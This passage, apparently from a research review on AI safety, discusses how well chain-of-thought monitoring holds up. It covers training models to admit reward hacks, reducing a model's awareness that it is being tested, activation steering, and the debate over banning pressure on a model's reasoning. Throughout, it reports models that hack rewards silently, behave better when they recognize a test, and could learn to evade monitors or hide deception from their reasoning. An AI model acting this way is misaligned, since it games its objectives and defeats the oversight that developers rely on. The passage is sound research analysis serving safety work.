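The method also helped models that nobody had deliberately degraded. On three sets of harmful requests, two monitors and a probe became better at predicting from partial reasoning whether a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model would respond safely. On one set, a monitor's accuracy rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, averaged over safe and unsafe responses. On a test of ethical judgments, a larger share of another model's chains of thought contained a passage that measurably affected its answer, though the difference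 was small compared with the uncertainty. Those chains of thought also became about twice as long.

Such training could teach a model to control how its reasoning looks. Anwar and colleagues found no meaningful increase in the shortened model's CoT-Control score after adjusting for length. But nobody has shown that the repaired models would stay monitorable if they were later trained under pressure to evade a monitor, or that the method works on problems that arise naturally in stronger agents.

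The reward favors reasoning that predicts the exact output, which may not be what a monitor needs. A chain of thought that drafts a program in full predicts the program very well, even without any mention of cheating. The draft can still help a monitor that can analyze code. In Yan and Hewitt's coding task, monitors caught more hacks when the reasoning included a draft of the solution. A draft would help less when the output looks innocent and only the motive is suspicious.

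### Training models to admit an exploit

Another approach is to teach a model to admit when it exploits a flaw. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this before reinforcement learning. They gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions with cues that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. When a cue changed the model's answer without appearing in its reasoning, another model edited the reasoning to acknowledge the cue. They then trained Llama on the edited examples, which used two kinds of cue.

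The researchers next trained the model with a flawed reward function that gave credit for the wrong answer whenever a cue was present. They compared it with an unprepared model and one that had first learned to ignore cues. The results are for cues that did not appear in the preparation.

| Preparation | Follows the cue after training | Admits it | Undetected hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | over 99% | about 11% | 88% |
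| Learned to ignore cues | over 99% | 1% | 99% |
| Learned to admit cues | over 99% | 94% | 6% |

All three models learned the hack, so teaching a model to ignore cues did not stop it from using them when the reward favored doing so. It also made the model less likely to mention a cue, both before and after reinforcement learning. If a developer suppresses a behavior without removing the incentive for it, the model may resume the behavior and say less about it.

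Learning to admit cues had raised the admission rate from 8% to only 43%. The rest of the increase came from reinforcement learning, although the reward depended only on the answer. In the simple model of training used earlier, open and silent hacks with equal rewards would have kept the same proportions, so something else must have favored the open ones. Turpin and colleagues suggest that admitting the cue makes it easier for the model to learn the hack by reasoning about it. A written plan to hack is useful to an agent for the same reason.

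The cues in this experiment are in the prompt, where a model can easily name them. Yan and Hewitt object that such methods require developers to know something about the hack in advance, while their own training with reward descriptions does not. Turpin's model did admit to cues it had not practiced on, but they were all similar hints. A flaw in a test program might be too different for the habit of admitting to cues to carry over.

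Both methods make the flaw in the reward easier to find, but the developer still has to fix it. Turpin's model followed the cues almost every time, and Yan and Hewitt's models also kept hacking in most attempts.

### Reducing test awareness without penalizing suspicion

Developers can reduce a model's suspicion of being tested by making the tests more realistic, much as they can reduce reward hacking by repairing the environment. Removing obvious cues, such as invented company names, gives the model less reason to suspect a test. This doesn't reward the model for keeping quiet about its suspicions, so mentions of testing remain useful evidence. In the notation v = r × m used earlier, suppose mentions fall from 30% to 10% of runs after the developer improves the tests. If the model still mentions half of the tests it recognizes, its recognition rate has fallen from 60% to 20%. This estimate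 is rough because a model may discuss subtle cues more than obvious ones.

Realistic tests are hard to build, and Claude models could often recognize even close reproductions of real deployment tasks as tests. Tests based on real conversations raise privacy problems, and an agent with real tools can do damage. Models may also get better at recognizing tests as quickly as developers improve the tests.

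A developer can also remove training tasks that reward a model for looking for a test. The earlier comparison of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 suggests that training on scenarios resembling alignment tests can make a model's good behavior depend more on test awareness, though the two models differ in other ways. Removing such scenarios would probably not be enough, because o3 wrote more about alignment tests during a stage of training that contained no alignment environments. The developer would also have to fix ordinary tasks where guessing what the grader checks earns extra reward.

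The effect depends on whether the developer removes the tasks or only the sentences. Many of the examples that OLMo 3 imitated mentioned tests. Filtering out those examples would probably make the model mention tests less, but it might still recognize tests just as often, as might also happen after a penalty.

Finally, a developer can measure how the model behaves when it is less aware of being tested, without retraining it. This is usually done by steering its activations away from the internal direction associated with testing, then repeating the test. In the earlier example, the model caused harm in 5% of the tests it recognized and 20% of the others. If steering lowered recognition from 60% to 20%, the measured rate of harm would rise from 11% to 17% (0.20 × 5% + 0.80 × 20%), much closer to the 20% expected in deployment.

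Steering can change other things too, which may explain some of the mixed results described earlier. A developer could steer along random directions at the same strength to see how much of the change comes from disruption alone. Confirming that steering has reduced silent recognition is also hard, because the detectors tested with the section-sign marker were unreliable.

The developer should not then train the model to score well on the same probe, because the model may learn to avoid detection, a risk OpenAI raised in its 2026 work on o3.

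### The dispute over a strict ban

thezvi argues for an absolute rule. Developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how it reached that output or on what their inspection tools reveal, because those tools are how they find out that a model is misbehaving. Baker and colleagues took a narrower position. They advised against strong pressure on the reasoning of frontier models until researchers understand it better, and hoped that future work would find a way to train reasoning without the drawbacks.

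Several results already described support exceptions to thezvi's rule. OpenAI's penalty improved its agent early in training, and Kaufmann and colleagues found that rewards that help the model do its task did not make its reasoning harder to monitor. Rewarding informative reasoning made degraded models better behaved and easier to monitor, but that reward is also CoT pressure, so the rule, taken literally, would forbid it.

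To use a light penalty safely, a developer has to know when to stop, and the number of flags doesn't show this. An independent check for hacks would, but if it is practical to run on every attempt, the developer can put it in the reward and penalize the hacks directly. A light penalty is therefore mainly useful when the check is practical only on a sample of attempts. Rewarding informative reasoning has a better justification, because a model can't earn the reward simply by leaving something out. So far, though, the evidence comes from a few controlled experiments.

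A ban is also easier to enforce than a limit on the amount of pressure. Software can detect whether a grader received the chain of thought, but people in a company might never agree on whether a penalty is light.

Redwood Research's reviewer worries that a ban on training directly on the chain of thought would get too much attention from activists and company staff, because habits inherited from earlier models and spillover from training on outputs may matter more than the small accidental exposures at OpenAI. A commenter on the review adds that training a new model to imitate any model's chains of thought might teach it that its reasoning should look nice, but is unsure how much this matters.

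Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, quoted by thezvi, agrees that it is probably better not to optimize against chains of thought, but worries that people treat this as a cure-all. A sufficiently capable deceptive model could choose to leave its deception out of its reasoning even if training never penalized that reasoning.

Both objections are reasons to think that a ban on penalizing suspicious reasoning would not be enough, but neither is an argument for penalizing it. thezvi partly agrees, since he considers direct pressure easy to avoid and indirect pressure hard. Any use of a monitor's findings that affects a later model exerts some pressure, including fixing a faulty environment. A rule against all such pressure would leave a developer with a reliable monitor but very few ways to use its results.
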